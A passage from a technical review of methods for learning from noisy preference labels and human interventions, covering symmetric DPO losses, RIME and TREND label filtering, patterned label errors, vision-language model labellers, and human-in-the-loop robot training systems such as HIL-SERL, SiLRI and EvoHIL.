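In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared robust DPO with losses that don't require knowing the label error rate. They trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 pairs each from Anthropic HH and UltraFeedback, after flipping some of the labels, and gave robust DPO the true error rate. They then measured how often another language model preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer.

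| Loss | Anthropic HH, no flips | Anthropic HH, 40% flipped | UltraFeedback, no flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 55.5% |
| Robust DPO | 84.4% | 79.7% | 60.4% | 55.2% |
| Sigmoid loss | 85.8% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 60.7% |

Robust DPO did no better than ordinary DPO, even with the right error rate. The sigmoid loss, ℓ(m) = 1/(1 + e^m), did better on both datasets. It is a *symmetric loss*, meaning that ℓ(m) + ℓ(-m) is the same for every m. Here the sum is always 1. For example, the loss is 0.12 at m = 2 and 0.88 at m = -2. If a share p of the labels is wrong, the average loss is (1 - 2p)·ℓ(m) + p. The model with the lowest loss on correct labels therefore also has the lowest loss on noisy ones, for any p below 0.5.

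The sigmoid loss acts as a soft version of the small-loss rule. At m = -5, where the model gives the label a very low probability, the DPO loss has a slope of 0.99 and the sigmoid loss a slope of only 0.007, so the label barely changes the model. As with the feedback-correction classifier, this is harmful when the model is confidently wrong, because the labels that could correct it have little effect.

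Nishimori and colleagues saw a larger benefit in a simpler test, where a network learned which of two handwritten digits was larger. At 40% noise, its accuracy was 58.3% with the DPO loss and 68.8% with the sigmoid loss. But in the language-model test, the sigmoid loss led by 1.3 and 3.0 points even with no labels flipped. Either the original datasets contained errors, or the loss has advantages unrelated to noise.

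The guarantee also assumes that the chance of an error doesn't depend on the answers. As an example of one-sided errors, Nishimori and colleagues describe an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answers to those of an older model. She is wrong every time the older model's answer is better, and no choice of loss can recover those preferences from her labels.

### Reasoning steps, where the labels need correcting

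Some errors depend so heavily on the individual case that overall error rates are of little use. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in *process reward models*, which score each step of a written solution. To label a step cheaply, a language model completes the solution from that point eight times, and the step counts as correct if at least one attempt reaches the right answer. A bad step therefore gets a good label if the model fixes the mistake in any of those attempts. A good step gets a bad label if all eight attempts go wrong after it.

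Xie and colleagues therefore correct the labels themselves. A second language model looks for completions that repaired the step, and the labelling procedure no longer counts these as successes. The process reward model is then trained on the new labels. Where its prediction differs from a label by more than a threshold, the prediction replaces the label, and the model is trained again.

On a test of finding errors in solutions, the model's average F1 score, which is high only if it recognises both faulty and correct solutions, rose from 30.4 to 44.3 after the first stage and 57.4 after the second. This is strong evidence that case-by-case correction can work. The practical benefit was smaller. When the model picked the best of eight solutions, accuracy rose from 71.5% to 75.9%, but taking the most common of the eight answers gave 75.8%.

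Like CANDERE-COACH's online training, the second stage can reinforce the model's own mistakes. In Xie and colleagues' comparison with human labels, about 31% of the step labels were still wrong after the first stage, although they argue that few errors remain by then. They didn't use the finished model for reinforcement learning.

### When to correct the update and when to filter

Filtering works better than correcting the update when feedback is scarce and a classifier can learn the task from a few trusted examples. In the earlier example with 30% noise, filtering and relabelling raised the minibatch's value from the equivalent of 41 clean labels to 136. Correcting the update would leave the value at 41 because it adds no information about which labels are wrong.

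Correcting the update makes more sense when feedback is plentiful, as it is with an automatic judge, and when the errors are mostly in one direction or the reward is balanced against another term. It also works better when the trainer is lenient and the agent is improving. For the trainer who approves 40% of bad pushes, the overall noise rate falls as the agent learns, so a filter set to the original rate starts flipping correct labels. A correction based on her a and b remains accurate because they stay at 0.4 and 0.

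But this correction requires estimates of a and b, and a clean set large enough for a filter may be too small to estimate them accurately. With 30 trusted labels and a true noise rate of 40%, the estimate will typically be off by about nine percentage points. An estimate of 31% would multiply the labels by 2.6, and one of 49% would multiply them by 50. The rates can also change during training. Gupta and Joshi describe a method by Cai and colleagues that keeps one of the rates up to date by sending about 10% of rejected answers to a second checker. The method improved on an uncorrected rule-based checker by 1.2 to 2.8 points.

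A correction based on overall error rates can make matters worse when the errors depend on the situation. Suppose the trainer who mislabels 70% of useful pushes towards the edge has an overall error rate of 30%. The feedback on those pushes averages -0.4 before the correction and -1 after it, so the agent learns to avoid them two and a half times as fast. Gupta and Joshi report a similar result in language models, where Cai and colleagues' correction failed even with the true error rates when the wrong reference answers came from the model's own mistakes.

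## Which errors do the filters miss?

Human errors often follow a pattern, but Li and colleagues tested CANDERE-COACH only with symmetric noise. The closest evidence on patterned errors comes from preference labels, which compare two recordings of an agent's behaviour.

### Filtering preference labels with RIME

Systems that learn from preference labels usually fit their reward function with the *Bradley-Terry model*, which turns predicted rewards into a probability. If R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of two recordings, the probability that the trainer prefers the first is

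P(first preferred) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

The probability depends only on the difference between the totals. If they are 5 and 3, the predicted probability that the trainer chooses the first recording is 0.88, and the cross-entropy loss is 0.13 if she does and 2.13 if she chooses the second. The small-loss rule needs no separate classifier here, because the loss of the reward model that trains the agent can also be used to assess the labels.

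*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) sets two thresholds on the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the label and the prediction. This divergence equals the cross-entropy loss when the label has a single winner. RIME keeps labels whose divergence is below the lower threshold, flips those above the upper one, and drops the rest.

The lower threshold comes from a short argument. If the loss on every correct label is at most ρ, the model gives the right answer a probability of at least e^(-ρ). A wrong label then has a probability of at most 1 - e^(-ρ), so its loss is at least about -ln ρ + ρ/2. RIME takes ρ from the labels it trusted at its last update and adds some tolerance for unfamiliar behaviour:

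lower threshold = -ln ρ + ρ/2 + β·s

Here s is the standard deviation of the divergences, and β falls from 3 to 1 during training. With ρ = 0.2 and s = 0.5, the threshold starts at 3.21 and falls to 2.21. RIME would at first accept any label to which the model assigns a probability of at least 4%, and the minimum would later rise to 11%. The upper threshold is fixed at 6.91, so RIME flips a label only when the model assigns it a probability below one in a thousand.

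RIME needs neither a clean set nor an estimate of the noise rate. It begins with a *warm start*, in which the agent explores before the trainer gives any labels and earns a reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. RIME trains the reward model to predict this novelty reward, which prevents an abrupt change when the real feedback begins. But this training doesn't teach the model the task, such as whether a robot should walk or lie down. Unlike CANDERE-COACH's classifier, which starts with some information about the task, RIME has to learn the task from the same noisy labels it is filtering.

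#### How RIME did with random errors

Cheng and colleagues compared RIME with PEBBLE, the unfiltered method it builds on. When labels were flipped at random at rates up to 30%, RIME had the higher average return in Walker, where a simulated two-legged body learns to walk (838 against 692), and in Quadruped (416 against 209). In HalfCheetah, a running task, the filter made almost no difference (602 against 605).

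In Walker at 30% noise, the warm start and the lower threshold mattered more than flipping. The full method scored 741, compared with 457 without the warm start, 492 without the lower threshold, and 693 without flipping.

RIME also did well with two less regular trainers. One was a scripted "myopic" trainer that gave more weight to the end of each recording. With this trainer, RIME scored 952 in Walker and PEBBLE scored 763. The other was a group of five students with no background in robotics, who gave 100 labels to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their labels contradicted a reward function written by experts, but the robot trained with RIME learned to do several backflips in a row.

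That success would be surprising if the students' errors had been random, because by the (1 - 2p)² rule, 100 labels at 40% noise carry about as much information as four clean ones. More likely, many of the disputed labels concerned pairs that were almost equally good, or the students judged by a reasonable standard that differed from the reward function's.

### TREND: three models and a few demonstrations

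A reward model that selects its own training data can reinforce its mistakes. To address this, *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) adapts Co-teaching by training three reward models in a ring. Each model passes the 60% of labels on which its loss is lowest to the next model, which trains on them.

TREND also uses one to three expert demonstrations. The agent learns to imitate them before it receives any preference labels and continues training on them afterwards. TREND therefore uses its trusted data to train the policy, whereas CANDERE-COACH uses its clean set to train the filter.

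The tests used simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, a standard benchmark. With 40% of labels flipped at random, TREND succeeded in more than 80% of attempts at pressing a button, opening a drawer and hammering a nail. In the button task, PEBBLE failed completely, the three-model filter alone succeeded in about 40% of attempts, and adding a single demonstration raised this to about 90%. Adding the demonstration to PEBBLE without the filter was not enough for good performance, so both the filter and the demonstration contributed.

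In the hammer task, about 80% of the labels that TREND used were correct. Out of 100 labels at 40% noise, it would keep 60, of which 48 are correct. By the same rule as before, those 60 are worth about 22 clean labels, while the unfiltered 100 are worth about four. This assumes that the remaining errors are random, but a trainer's errors may not be random even before filtering.

### Errors that follow a pattern

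In their 2026 study of preference labels, Li and colleagues tested RIME on errors that depend on what the recordings contain. A scripted trainer compared the true rewards of two recordings, and the experimenters then made 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of its labels wrong. They ran each condition five times and chose the errors in several ways:

- **Similar recordings.** The trainer makes more mistakes when two recordings are alike. One version measures the distance between the raw states and actions, and another compares short codes produced by a neural network that compresses recordings.
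- **Feature magnitude.** Errors depend on how much the recordings differ in one feature, such as the torque at the robot's joints. Large torques can make movement look unstable.
- **Small margin.** The trainer is wrong about the pairs whose totals the reward model predicts to be closest.
- **Hybrids.** A weighted score combines a small margin with one of the other criteria.

An adversarial version picks the wrong labels to which the reward model assigns the highest probability. Picking them requires knowing the right answers, so this version is a stress test rather than a model of a person.

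The table shows RIME's average final return for the three walking and running tasks.

| Errors | HalfCheetah, 20% | HalfCheetah, 40% | Walker, 20% | Walker, 40% | Quadruped, 20% | Quadruped, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 555 | 309 | 633 | 120 | 328 | 102 |
| Similar (raw distance) | 568 | 270 | 658 | 360 | 278 | 89 |
| Similar (compressed) | 532 | 212 | 814 | 94 | 317 | 130 |
| Feature magnitude | 594 | 114 | 723 | 271 | 419 | 107 |
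| Small margin | 455 | 2 | 674 | 113 | 340 | 120 |
| Margin and raw distance | 508 | 0.04 | 660 | 170 | 231 | 91 |
| Margin and compressed distance | 410 | 251 | 639 | 84 | 371 | 120 |
| Margin and magnitude | 497 | 79 | 560 | 90 | 312 | 58 |
| Adversarial | 531 | 26 | 822 | 217 | 432 | 79 |

The clearest result is in HalfCheetah at 40% noise, where RIME scored 309 with uniform errors, 2 with errors on small margins, and almost nothing with the hybrid of small margins and raw distance. The uniform runs had a standard deviation of about 100, so chance can't plausibly explain the gap.

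On Walker, by contrast, RIME scored three times as high at 40% noise when the errors fell on similar recordings as when they were spread uniformly. Nearly identical recordings usually have nearly identical true rewards, so ranking them in the wrong order does little harm.

Across the three tasks, patterned or adversarial errors lowered the return more than uniform errors in 65 of 96 comparisons: 30 of 32 in HalfCheetah, 24 of 32 in Quadruped and 11 of 32 in Walker. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The eight kinds of error in each condition also share one baseline of five runs with uniform errors, so if those runs had high returns by chance, all eight kinds would look more harmful than they are.

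The evidence from Meta-World is more consistent. On three robot-arm tasks, the published returns were lower with non-uniform errors than with uniform ones in 49 of 60 comparisons (the paper's summary counts 47). If we exclude feature-magnitude errors, which were often easier than uniform ones, the count is 45 of 48. In the button task at 40% noise, RIME scored 1,238 with uniform errors and 68 with small-margin errors.

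#### How realistic are these errors?

Small-margin noise causes more errors than human uncertainty would. A person who can't tell two recordings apart will guess and be right half the time, but a trainer with this noise mislabels every pair whose margin is below the threshold. The noise also depends on the reward model's uncertainty, which a person can't see, and changes as the model learns.

Two other details make the results harder to interpret. For the hybrid of margin and magnitude, Li and colleagues tried several weightings and reported an "optimum" one for each task and noise rate. If that means the most damaging weighting, the comparison with uniform noise is biased. The published formula for feature-magnitude noise also gives each pair of recordings an error probability that depends on their order, and the probabilities for the two orders add up to one. If the order were random, the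 error rate would average 50%, so the experimenters must have adjusted the formula to reach the stated rates.

### Did unfiltered methods do better?

Li and colleagues also tested PEBBLE and two extensions of it that don't filter feedback. RUNE encourages the agent to explore where its reward models disagree, and SURF uses its reward model to label extra pairs. Li and colleagues report that RIME failed to come first in 94% of cases in HalfCheetah, 63% in Walker and 56% in Quadruped.

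RIME does better on the final returns in the appendix. In a count from those tables, it failed to come first in 81%, 50% and 28% of conditions. The paper's percentages may come from the learning curves instead. With four methods compared, a method no better than the others would miss first place 75% of the time, so only the HalfCheetah result is clear evidence against RIME.

The comparison with PEBBLE is more informative because RIME adds its filter and warm start to that method. Under patterned errors, RIME had the higher final return in 54 of 84 walking and running conditions and 39 of 48 Meta-World conditions. Under uniform errors, it did so in 8 of 12 and 12 of 12, respectively. RIME therefore still usually did better than PEBBLE under patterned errors, but less reliably than under uniform ones.

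RIME's failures could be severe. In HalfCheetah at 40% noise, RIME scored 0.04 with the hybrid errors, while PEBBLE scored 280 with the same hybrid and 188 with small-margin errors. The wrong labels differed somewhat between the two methods because each method's reward model determined which margins were small. HalfCheetah was also the task where RIME had shown no advantage in its original tests.

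### Vision-language models as trainers

A vision-language model can compare recordings without human help, and its mistakes come from the model rather than from a formula. Li and colleagues used the 2025 Qwen2.5-VL series. They showed the model two images, asked it to describe the differences, and then asked which image was closer to the goal. They discarded the pairs it couldn't rank.

| Task and model size | Wrong labels | Return with the model's labels | Return with uniform errors at the same rate |
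|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole, 7 billion parameters | 45.8% | -201 | -2,237 |
| Cart Pole, 32 billion | 7.0% | -158 | -22 |
| Cart Pole, 72 billion | 0.8% | -46 | -23 |
| Soccer, 7 billion | 46.3% | 5 | 67 |
| Soccer, 32 billion | 35.6% | 301 | 362 |
| Soccer, 72 billion | 29.6% | 85 | 3 |

In Cart Pole, the agent learned the task even though the smallest model was wrong almost half the time. When the errors were uniform but just as frequent, the agent failed completely. The vision-language model made most of its mistakes on nearly identical images, such as two poles leaning at similar angles in opposite directions.

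As a simplified example, suppose 90% of pairs are so close that the trainer guesses, and she judges the other 10% perfectly. Her error rate is 45%, but out of 1,000 labels, 100 come from clear comparisons and are all correct. If the same 45% error rate were spread evenly across all pairs, 1,000 labels would give only about as much information as 10 error-free labels.

This explanation fits the larger models less well. With 7% of labels wrong, the agent did worse with the vision-language model's errors than with uniform errors. Li and colleagues ran the larger models only once each, so that difference may be chance. Their suggestion that the smallest model was the most effective teacher is uncertain for the same reason, especially since the largest model produced the best final return.

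In Meta-World's soccer task, none of the models taught the robot to move the ball into the goal. The task requires judging depth, and the goal sometimes hid the ball. In one pair, the ball was already in the goal, but the model described it as out of view and chose the other image. Mistakes like this can do much more harm than confusing two similar angles, because they penalise the robot for succeeding.

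TREND's results also depended on the task. Gemini-1.5-Flash, an older Google model, mislabelled 36.4% of pairs on a drawer-opening task. TREND still succeeded about 90% of the time, compared with about 20% for an unfiltered method and 40% when that method was given one demonstration. On the button and hammer tasks, the model's error rate reached 50%, and TREND performed poorly.

Newer models are better trainers. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna rank three to five images at a time. They used the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry by treating a ranking as repeated choices of the best remaining image. Their best setup reached an average success rate of 86% and matched an oracle baseline on the drawer task, but they warn that similar images are hard to rank. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) compares single images because vision-language models remain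 less reliable with several images or video in complex scenes.

### Why loss-based filters miss these errors

#### The network can learn the mistakes

The small-loss rule depends on networks learning correct labels before they memorise wrong ones. If the errors follow a visible pattern, a network can learn that pattern instead of memorising each error, and the wrong labels then have low losses.

In *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) found evidence that labeling errors can depend on the individual photograph, using a million clothing photographs with labels taken from shopping websites. If the errors had been random within each type of clothing, no network could have predicted more than about 62% of the labels on new photographs. Their network predicted 84%, so it must have learned to predict many of the errors. The 62% limit relies on error rates estimated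 from a smaller set of checked labels, but the gap is large.

In one experiment, researchers mislabelled the images that were most confusing for a network. Other networks fitted these errors more easily than random errors, and their accuracy on correctly labelled images peaked at a lower level. For handwritten digits, accuracy began to fall very early in training, which leaves a filter little time to use the difference in loss between correct and incorrect labels.

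Filtering still helped. With 40% of the digits mislabelled in this way, Co-teaching reached 79.3% accuracy, compared with 65.8% for ordinary training. On the small photographs in CIFAR-10, Co-teaching reached 78.7% and ordinary training 75.7%.

Predictable errors also make it difficult to measure what a network has memorised. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) proposes a measure of memorisation but notes that it may also count patterns the network learned from the noise when errors depend on the input.

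#### The model has no opinion

At its decision boundary, a model assigns both answers the same probability. For a preference label, this happens when the predicted totals are equal. Each answer then has a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69, so the loss does not indicate which answer is right. In the RIME example above, either answer would easily pass the filter.

If a wrong label passes the filter, the reward model learns to rank the pair in the wrong order, and later correct labels for similar pairs have higher losses. Small-margin noise causes this wherever the model is still undecided, which probably explains why it did so much damage in HalfCheetah.

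Chen and colleagues point out that if errors cluster near the boundary, removing them also removes most of the examples from that region. Even with a perfect filter, the remaining labels would then be correct but would underrepresent the cases where feedback would improve the model most.

#### The hardest errors to catch aren't always the most harmful

*Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues, 2022) compared errors near the true boundary with errors far from it, using artificial data for which the exact boundary was known. Mislabelling the clearest examples, those far from the boundary, did the most harm, even at noise rates of 10% and 20%, because a cluster of such errors can create a new boundary in the wrong place.

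Co-teaching helped at 10% noise in these tests but did worse than ordinary training at higher noise rates. The pattern of errors mattered less on CIFAR-10. With 40% of labels wrong and each class mislabeled as one other class, Co-teaching's accuracy was 64.0% when the errors depended on the image and 67.8% when they depended only on the class.

Oyen and colleagues measured distance from the true boundary, whereas small-margin noise depends on distance from the reward model's current boundary. These findings therefore don't necessarily conflict with the damage from small-margin errors in HalfCheetah. Early in training, the reward model may score two recordings equally even though one is clearly better, so the "uncertain" pairs can include some of the most important ones.

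The adversarial errors in Walker are also hard to catch but not especially harmful. RIME did better with them than with uniform errors at all four noise rates. A wrong label that the reward model already agrees with has little effect on the model and mainly preserves an existing mistake. A surprising wrong label that gets through the filter can introduce a new mistake.

#### What helps besides a better loss threshold

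Knowing where a trainer makes mistakes can make up for some of the information missing from the loss. On the Walker task, Li and colleagues gave the system the information that errors were more common for similar recordings and trained it only on the least similar pairs. This consistently beat RIME when the system was also given the noise rate. When it wasn't, using only the least similar half still helped at 30% and 40% noise. The method requires someone to know the trainer's weakness in advance.

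*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) instead puts all the preferred recordings in one group and all the rejected ones in another, without judging individual labels. A network learns what distinguishes the groups, and the agent earns reward for behaving like the preferred group. The agent's performance stayed stable when extra label errors were added at rates up to 20%, but every method got worse at 40%. Some rival methods lost as much as 73% of their return on certain datasets at rates up to 20%.

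A classifier trained on the recordings a trainer accepted and rejected should tolerate mistakes about near-identical recordings, since swapping them barely changes either group. It would be less likely to correct a trainer who consistently rejects one kind of good behaviour, because most examples of that behaviour would be in the rejected group.

### What carries over to approval and disapproval?

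CANDERE-COACH's classifier can also learn predictable errors, and its clean set prevents this only if it includes the kinds of cases where they occur. Gui and colleagues found that small-loss selection becomes more accurate as the classifier gets closer to the ideal one, so a good clean set should still give the method an advantage over RIME.

The boundary problem should carry over too. The Cart Pole trainer described earlier guesses whenever the pole is nearly upright, which is 60% of the time, so the overall noise rate is 30%. If the classifier has learned the clear cases but does no better than chance when the pole is nearly upright, then out of 100 labels, the filter keeps all 40 from the clear cases and 30 of the 60 guesses. It flips 18 of the other guesses and drops 12.

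| | Labels used | Share right overall | Share right when nearly upright |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100 | 70% | 50% |
| Filter, without flipping | 70 | 79% | 50% |
| Filter, with flipping | 88 | 73% | 50% |

Dropping suspect labels improves the pure ratio by nine percentage points overall but makes no difference in states where the trainer needs correcting. Reporting only the overall ratio would make the filter look more useful than it was. Experimenters would need to report the ratio separately for different kinds of state to detect the problem.

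Other preference results may not apply. A trainer who judges one action at a time can't confuse two similar recordings. The nearest equivalent is misjudging an action in a state where several actions are almost equally good, which should also do little harm. If most human errors are of this kind, CANDERE-COACH might work better with people than in its tests with random errors. A wrong comparison between two long recordings affects the predicted rewards of many states and actions, while a wrong approval affects only one action or a few recent ones. We therefore can't use the collapse in HalfCheetah to predict how badly an evaluative-feedback filter would fail.

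REPaIR's simulations included evaluative feedback that was wrong in particular states, but REPaIR could check that feedback against the task's reward. A direct test of CANDERE-COACH would keep the overall noise rate at 30% and vary whether the errors are spread evenly, fall near the upright position, or fall on useful pushes towards the edge. It should also vary whether the clean set covers those states.

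## How is inconsistent human input handled when real robots are trained?

People who train real robots today watch the robot, take over the controls when it gets into trouble, and confirm when it has finished the task. They rarely approve or reject single actions, so their mistakes are of different kinds. They can take over late or not at all, and their corrections can be clumsy.

### HIL-SERL: learning from takeovers

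The usual reference system is HIL-SERL, described by Luo, Xu and colleagues in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Before training, an operator steers the robot through the task to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. A *success classifier* learns to distinguish the two using camera images, then supplies a reward of 1 when the task looks complete and 0 otherwise. The operator also records 20 to 30 demonstrations.

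During training, the operator can take control at any moment with a 3D mouse, and her commands replace the policy's. The system stores the demonstrations and her takeovers in one replay buffer, and everything the robot does during training, including the takeovers, in another. Each training batch draws half its data from each buffer, so human data make up a much larger share of the batches than of the data collected.

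In HIL-SERL, a critic estimates Q(s, a) from the success rewards, and the policy shifts towards actions with higher estimates, whether or not the operator chose them. If the operator corrects the robot clumsily, the robot can still learn a better movement. HG-DAgger trains the policy to imitate the operator's takeovers, so the robot would learn the clumsy movement.

Luo and colleagues trained robot arms on tasks such as inserting a memory card, assembling a shelf and fitting a timing belt. The trained policies succeeded in every test attempt, mostly after 1 to 2.5 hours of training, while imitation learning had an average success rate of 49.7%. Human takeovers made a large difference on the harder tasks. With 200 demonstrations and no takeovers, the robot inserted the memory card 48% of the time and never fitted a car dashboard panel.

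They also warn operators against repeatedly making long takeovers that end in success, because the critic then overestimates the value of the robot's actions. One likely reason is that the operator's success raises the estimated value of what the robot did before the takeover. Suppose the robot makes a mistake and the operator needs 20 steps to finish the task. With a discount factor of 0.97, her success is worth 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54 when she takes over, and nearly all of that value passes back to the mistake.

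### How takeovers and confirmations go wrong

*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) gives the example of a robot that drifts off its path. If the operator takes over just before it hits a tree, the robot learns to avoid trees but not to stay on the path. When people supervised the paper's simulated agents, they sometimes took over too late to prevent a crash, either because they didn't react in time or because they had waited to see whether the agent would recover by itself. Zhu and colleagues expect such delays to grow as people come to trust the policy.

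Even an attentive person responds to a run of actions rather than a single bad one. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. They took over when the robot had stopped making progress for a while, and the quality of its current action was almost the same whether or not they took over. A system that attributes a takeover to the robot's last action may therefore pick the wrong action.

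Operators also vary in when they take over, even when they see the same failure again. For *GAINS*, a 2026 method described below, two operators watched 100 videos of robot failures five times each and marked when they would take over. More than half of the takeovers shifted by over a third of a second between viewings. For one operator, 13% shifted by more than 3.3 seconds. The raters described in an earlier section were also inconsistent when they saw the same robot clips twice, but they only had to choose a label, rather than a time to take over.

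The corrections can also be poor. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people performed worse when they took over from the robot than when they demonstrated the whole task. Some corrections were reasonable but followed a different strategy, such as grasping an object from the left when the robot was learning to grasp it from the right.

When an operator doesn't confirm success, it is as ambiguous as when a trainer gives no feedback. The operator may have seen a failure, forgotten to press the button, or not pressed it yet.

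### GAINS: treat takeovers as random

*GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the robot a reward of +10 for success and -1 for the step just before a takeover. It models the takeover as random, so the same action in the same state can lead to different returns depending on what the operator does. GAINS learns the distribution of these returns, rather than only the average return that an ordinary critic learns. It uses two critics that each predict 25 *quantiles*, which are evenly spaced points from the worst likely return to the best.

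During training, the robot chooses each action by sampling several candidates and comparing only the lower part of their return distributions. Suppose one push returns 8 with probability 0.6 and -1 with probability 0.4, while another always returns 4. The first has the higher average, 4.4, but the worst half of its outcomes averages (0.4 × (-1) + 0.1 × 8)/0.5 = 0.8, so the robot chooses the second.

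Zhang and colleagues tested GAINS on four simulated tasks and two real ones, picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug. In the simulated box-arranging task, GAINS succeeded 94% of the time, which they report as 67% better than HIL-SERL, probably meaning percentage points. On the two easiest simulated tasks, a method that imitates the better actions did about as well. On the real robots, GAINS passed 90% success within 35 to 60 minutes, in three runs per task.

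These results are less informative about human error than they appear, because people in the simulations decided only when to take over, and trained expert policies carried out the corrections. For the two hardest tasks, where GAINS had its clearest lead, those experts had learned with GAINS. Removing the cautious choice of actions lowered success on the box task by 13.4%, while removing an adjustment for large, rare rewards lowered it by 30.7%. Much of the improvement may therefore come from handling sparse rewards better.

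GAINS also doesn't estimate how late a takeover was. It assigns the -1 to the step just before the takeover, even if the mistake happened two seconds earlier. Zhu and colleagues deal with delay more directly by asking the operator afterwards roughly how much error she tolerated. Using her answers to learn which earlier actions were bad reduced crashes in their simulations.

### SiLRI: imitate people where they are consistent

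Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, noticed that operators who hung a decorative knot on a hook picked it up in much the same way each time but moved inconsistently near the hook. Their method, SiLRI, trains a model of the human on the demonstrations and takeovers. For each state, the model predicts the average human action, β(s), and its standard deviation, σ(s). The policy then minimises

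[-Q(s, π(s)) + λ(s)·‖π(s) - β(s)‖²] / (1 + λ(s))

where π(s) is the robot's action. The first term favours a high return and the second favours imitation. The weight λ(s) rises when the squared distance between the two actions exceeds 6σ(s) + 0.1, and falls towards zero when it doesn't.

If the squared distance is 0.5, λ rises where the human is consistent (σ = 0.05), because the distance exceeds the limit of 0.4. Where the human is less consistent (σ = 0.2), the limit is 1.3, so λ falls. Imitation has three quarters of the weight at λ = 3 and about a quarter at λ = 0.3. In a cabinet-opening task, the average λ rose above 1 early in training and settled around 0.3.

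Zhao and colleagues tested SiLRI on eight real tasks with two kinds of robot arm, and the same person operated every method on a given task. On the knot-hanging task, SiLRI succeeded every time after 60 minutes of training. HG-DAgger's success rate fell to 40% as poor corrections accumulated, and HIL-SERL never succeeded without help.

They also compared a skilled operator with an unskilled one on Push-T, in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into position. The skilled operator needed 99 steps on average and the unskilled one 125. Across both operators, SiLRI's success rate stayed around 74%, while HG-DAgger's averaged 63% with a lower confidence bound of 40%. This is the most direct test of operator skill in these studies, but it had only one training run per person, so it can't separate the operator's effect from ordinary variation between runs.

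SiLRI's main weakness is that an operator who always makes the same bad correction produces a small σ, so the method keeps the robot close to her mistake. If she sometimes grasps from the left and sometimes from the right, both grasps may be fine, but their average could send the gripper into the middle of the object, although a large σ would at least loosen the constraint there.

A single σ per state may also be too coarse. In *BEE*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured corrections to a robot arm plugging in a phone charger and found that the spread of the corrections differed about threefold between its joints. BEE therefore sets a separate tolerance for each dimension of the action. On a task of hanging up a snack packet, it did much better than a version with one tolerance per state.

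#### A less favourable re-test

In *ReF-HIL*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the public code for HIL-SERL and SiLRI on their own robot. Their method, also called ReF-HIL, learns a separate value estimate from successful human runs and keeps the policy near human actions. The table shows success rates without human help.

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | SiLRI | ReF-HIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
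| Push-T | 86.7% | 16.7% | 55.0% | 100% |
| Unscrewing a cap | 76.7% | 1.7% | 36.7% | 100% |
| Fitting a gear | 38.3% | 6.7% | 10.0% | 95.0% |
| Inserting a plug | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Routing two cables | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 95.0% |

The Push-T figures are fairly close to those in the SiLRI paper, where HIL-SERL scored 27% and SiLRI 67%. The contrast with HIL-SERL's original results is sharper, and training time may explain part of it. ReF-HIL reached 90% success in 18 to 63 minutes, whereas HIL-SERL's original USB task took 2.5 hours. Plain imitation beat both older methods on every task here, so treating the operator's actions as unreliable isn't always worth the extra exploration.

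### EvoHIL: keep the success classifier up to date

All of these systems depend on detecting when the robot has succeeded, and small error rates add up over many steps. If a classifier wrongly reports success on 1% of images, and its errors are independent, a failed attempt of 100 steps has a 63% chance of receiving a false reward. Changes in lighting make the errors more common.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *EvoHIL*, keep training the classifier during the robot's training, using the operator's confirmations. The robot gets its reward when the operator confirms success or when the classifier gives success a probability above 0.95 for two images in a row. Several rules limit what the classifier can learn from its own output:

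- Only a human confirmation can create a positive training label. If the classifier reports success and the operator presses nothing, the image counts as a failure for training.
- A new version must reach a balanced accuracy of 92% on held-out labels. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on successes and on failures.)
- Each accepted version shifts the working classifier's parameters only a tenth of the way towards its own.
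- The training loss penalises predictions that move far from those of the original classifier.

Under the first rule, unconfirmed successes become false negatives. Zhang and colleagues write the chance of a confirmation as q × P(success), where q is the chance that the operator confirms a real success. If q is the same for every image, the classifier can still rank images correctly. If q varies, the ranking can be wrong. Suppose the operator confirms 80% of successes when the plug is in clear view, but only 40% when the robot's hand hides it. A certain success with the plug hidden then gets a positive label 40% of the time. A clear image with a 0.6 probability of success gets one 48% of the time, so it ranks higher.

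A good classifier could make this worse. When it detects success before the operator presses the button, the attempt ends and the image of that success becomes a negative example. The accuracy check can't detect the problem because its held-out labels follow the same rule.

EvoHIL was tested on six real-world tasks with two kinds of robot arm. In a candy-pushing task whose scene changed twice, the updated classifier agreed with the confirmation labels about 96% of the time by the end, compared with 46% for the original. In the harder task of putting away a medicine box, agreement was 91% for the updated classifier and 40% for the original. These percentages measure agreement with the operator's button presses, not with actual success.

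Under changed lighting, the full EvoHIL system succeeded in 73% to 100% of attempts, depending on the task, and HIL-SERL in 13% to 50%. EvoHIL also trained on artificially relit images, so the classifier isn't the only difference between the two systems. Without classifier updates, success fell from 93% to 70% in the candy task and from 73% to 47% in the medicine task. Each figure comes from one selected policy.

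#### Would these safeguards help a feedback-correction classifier?

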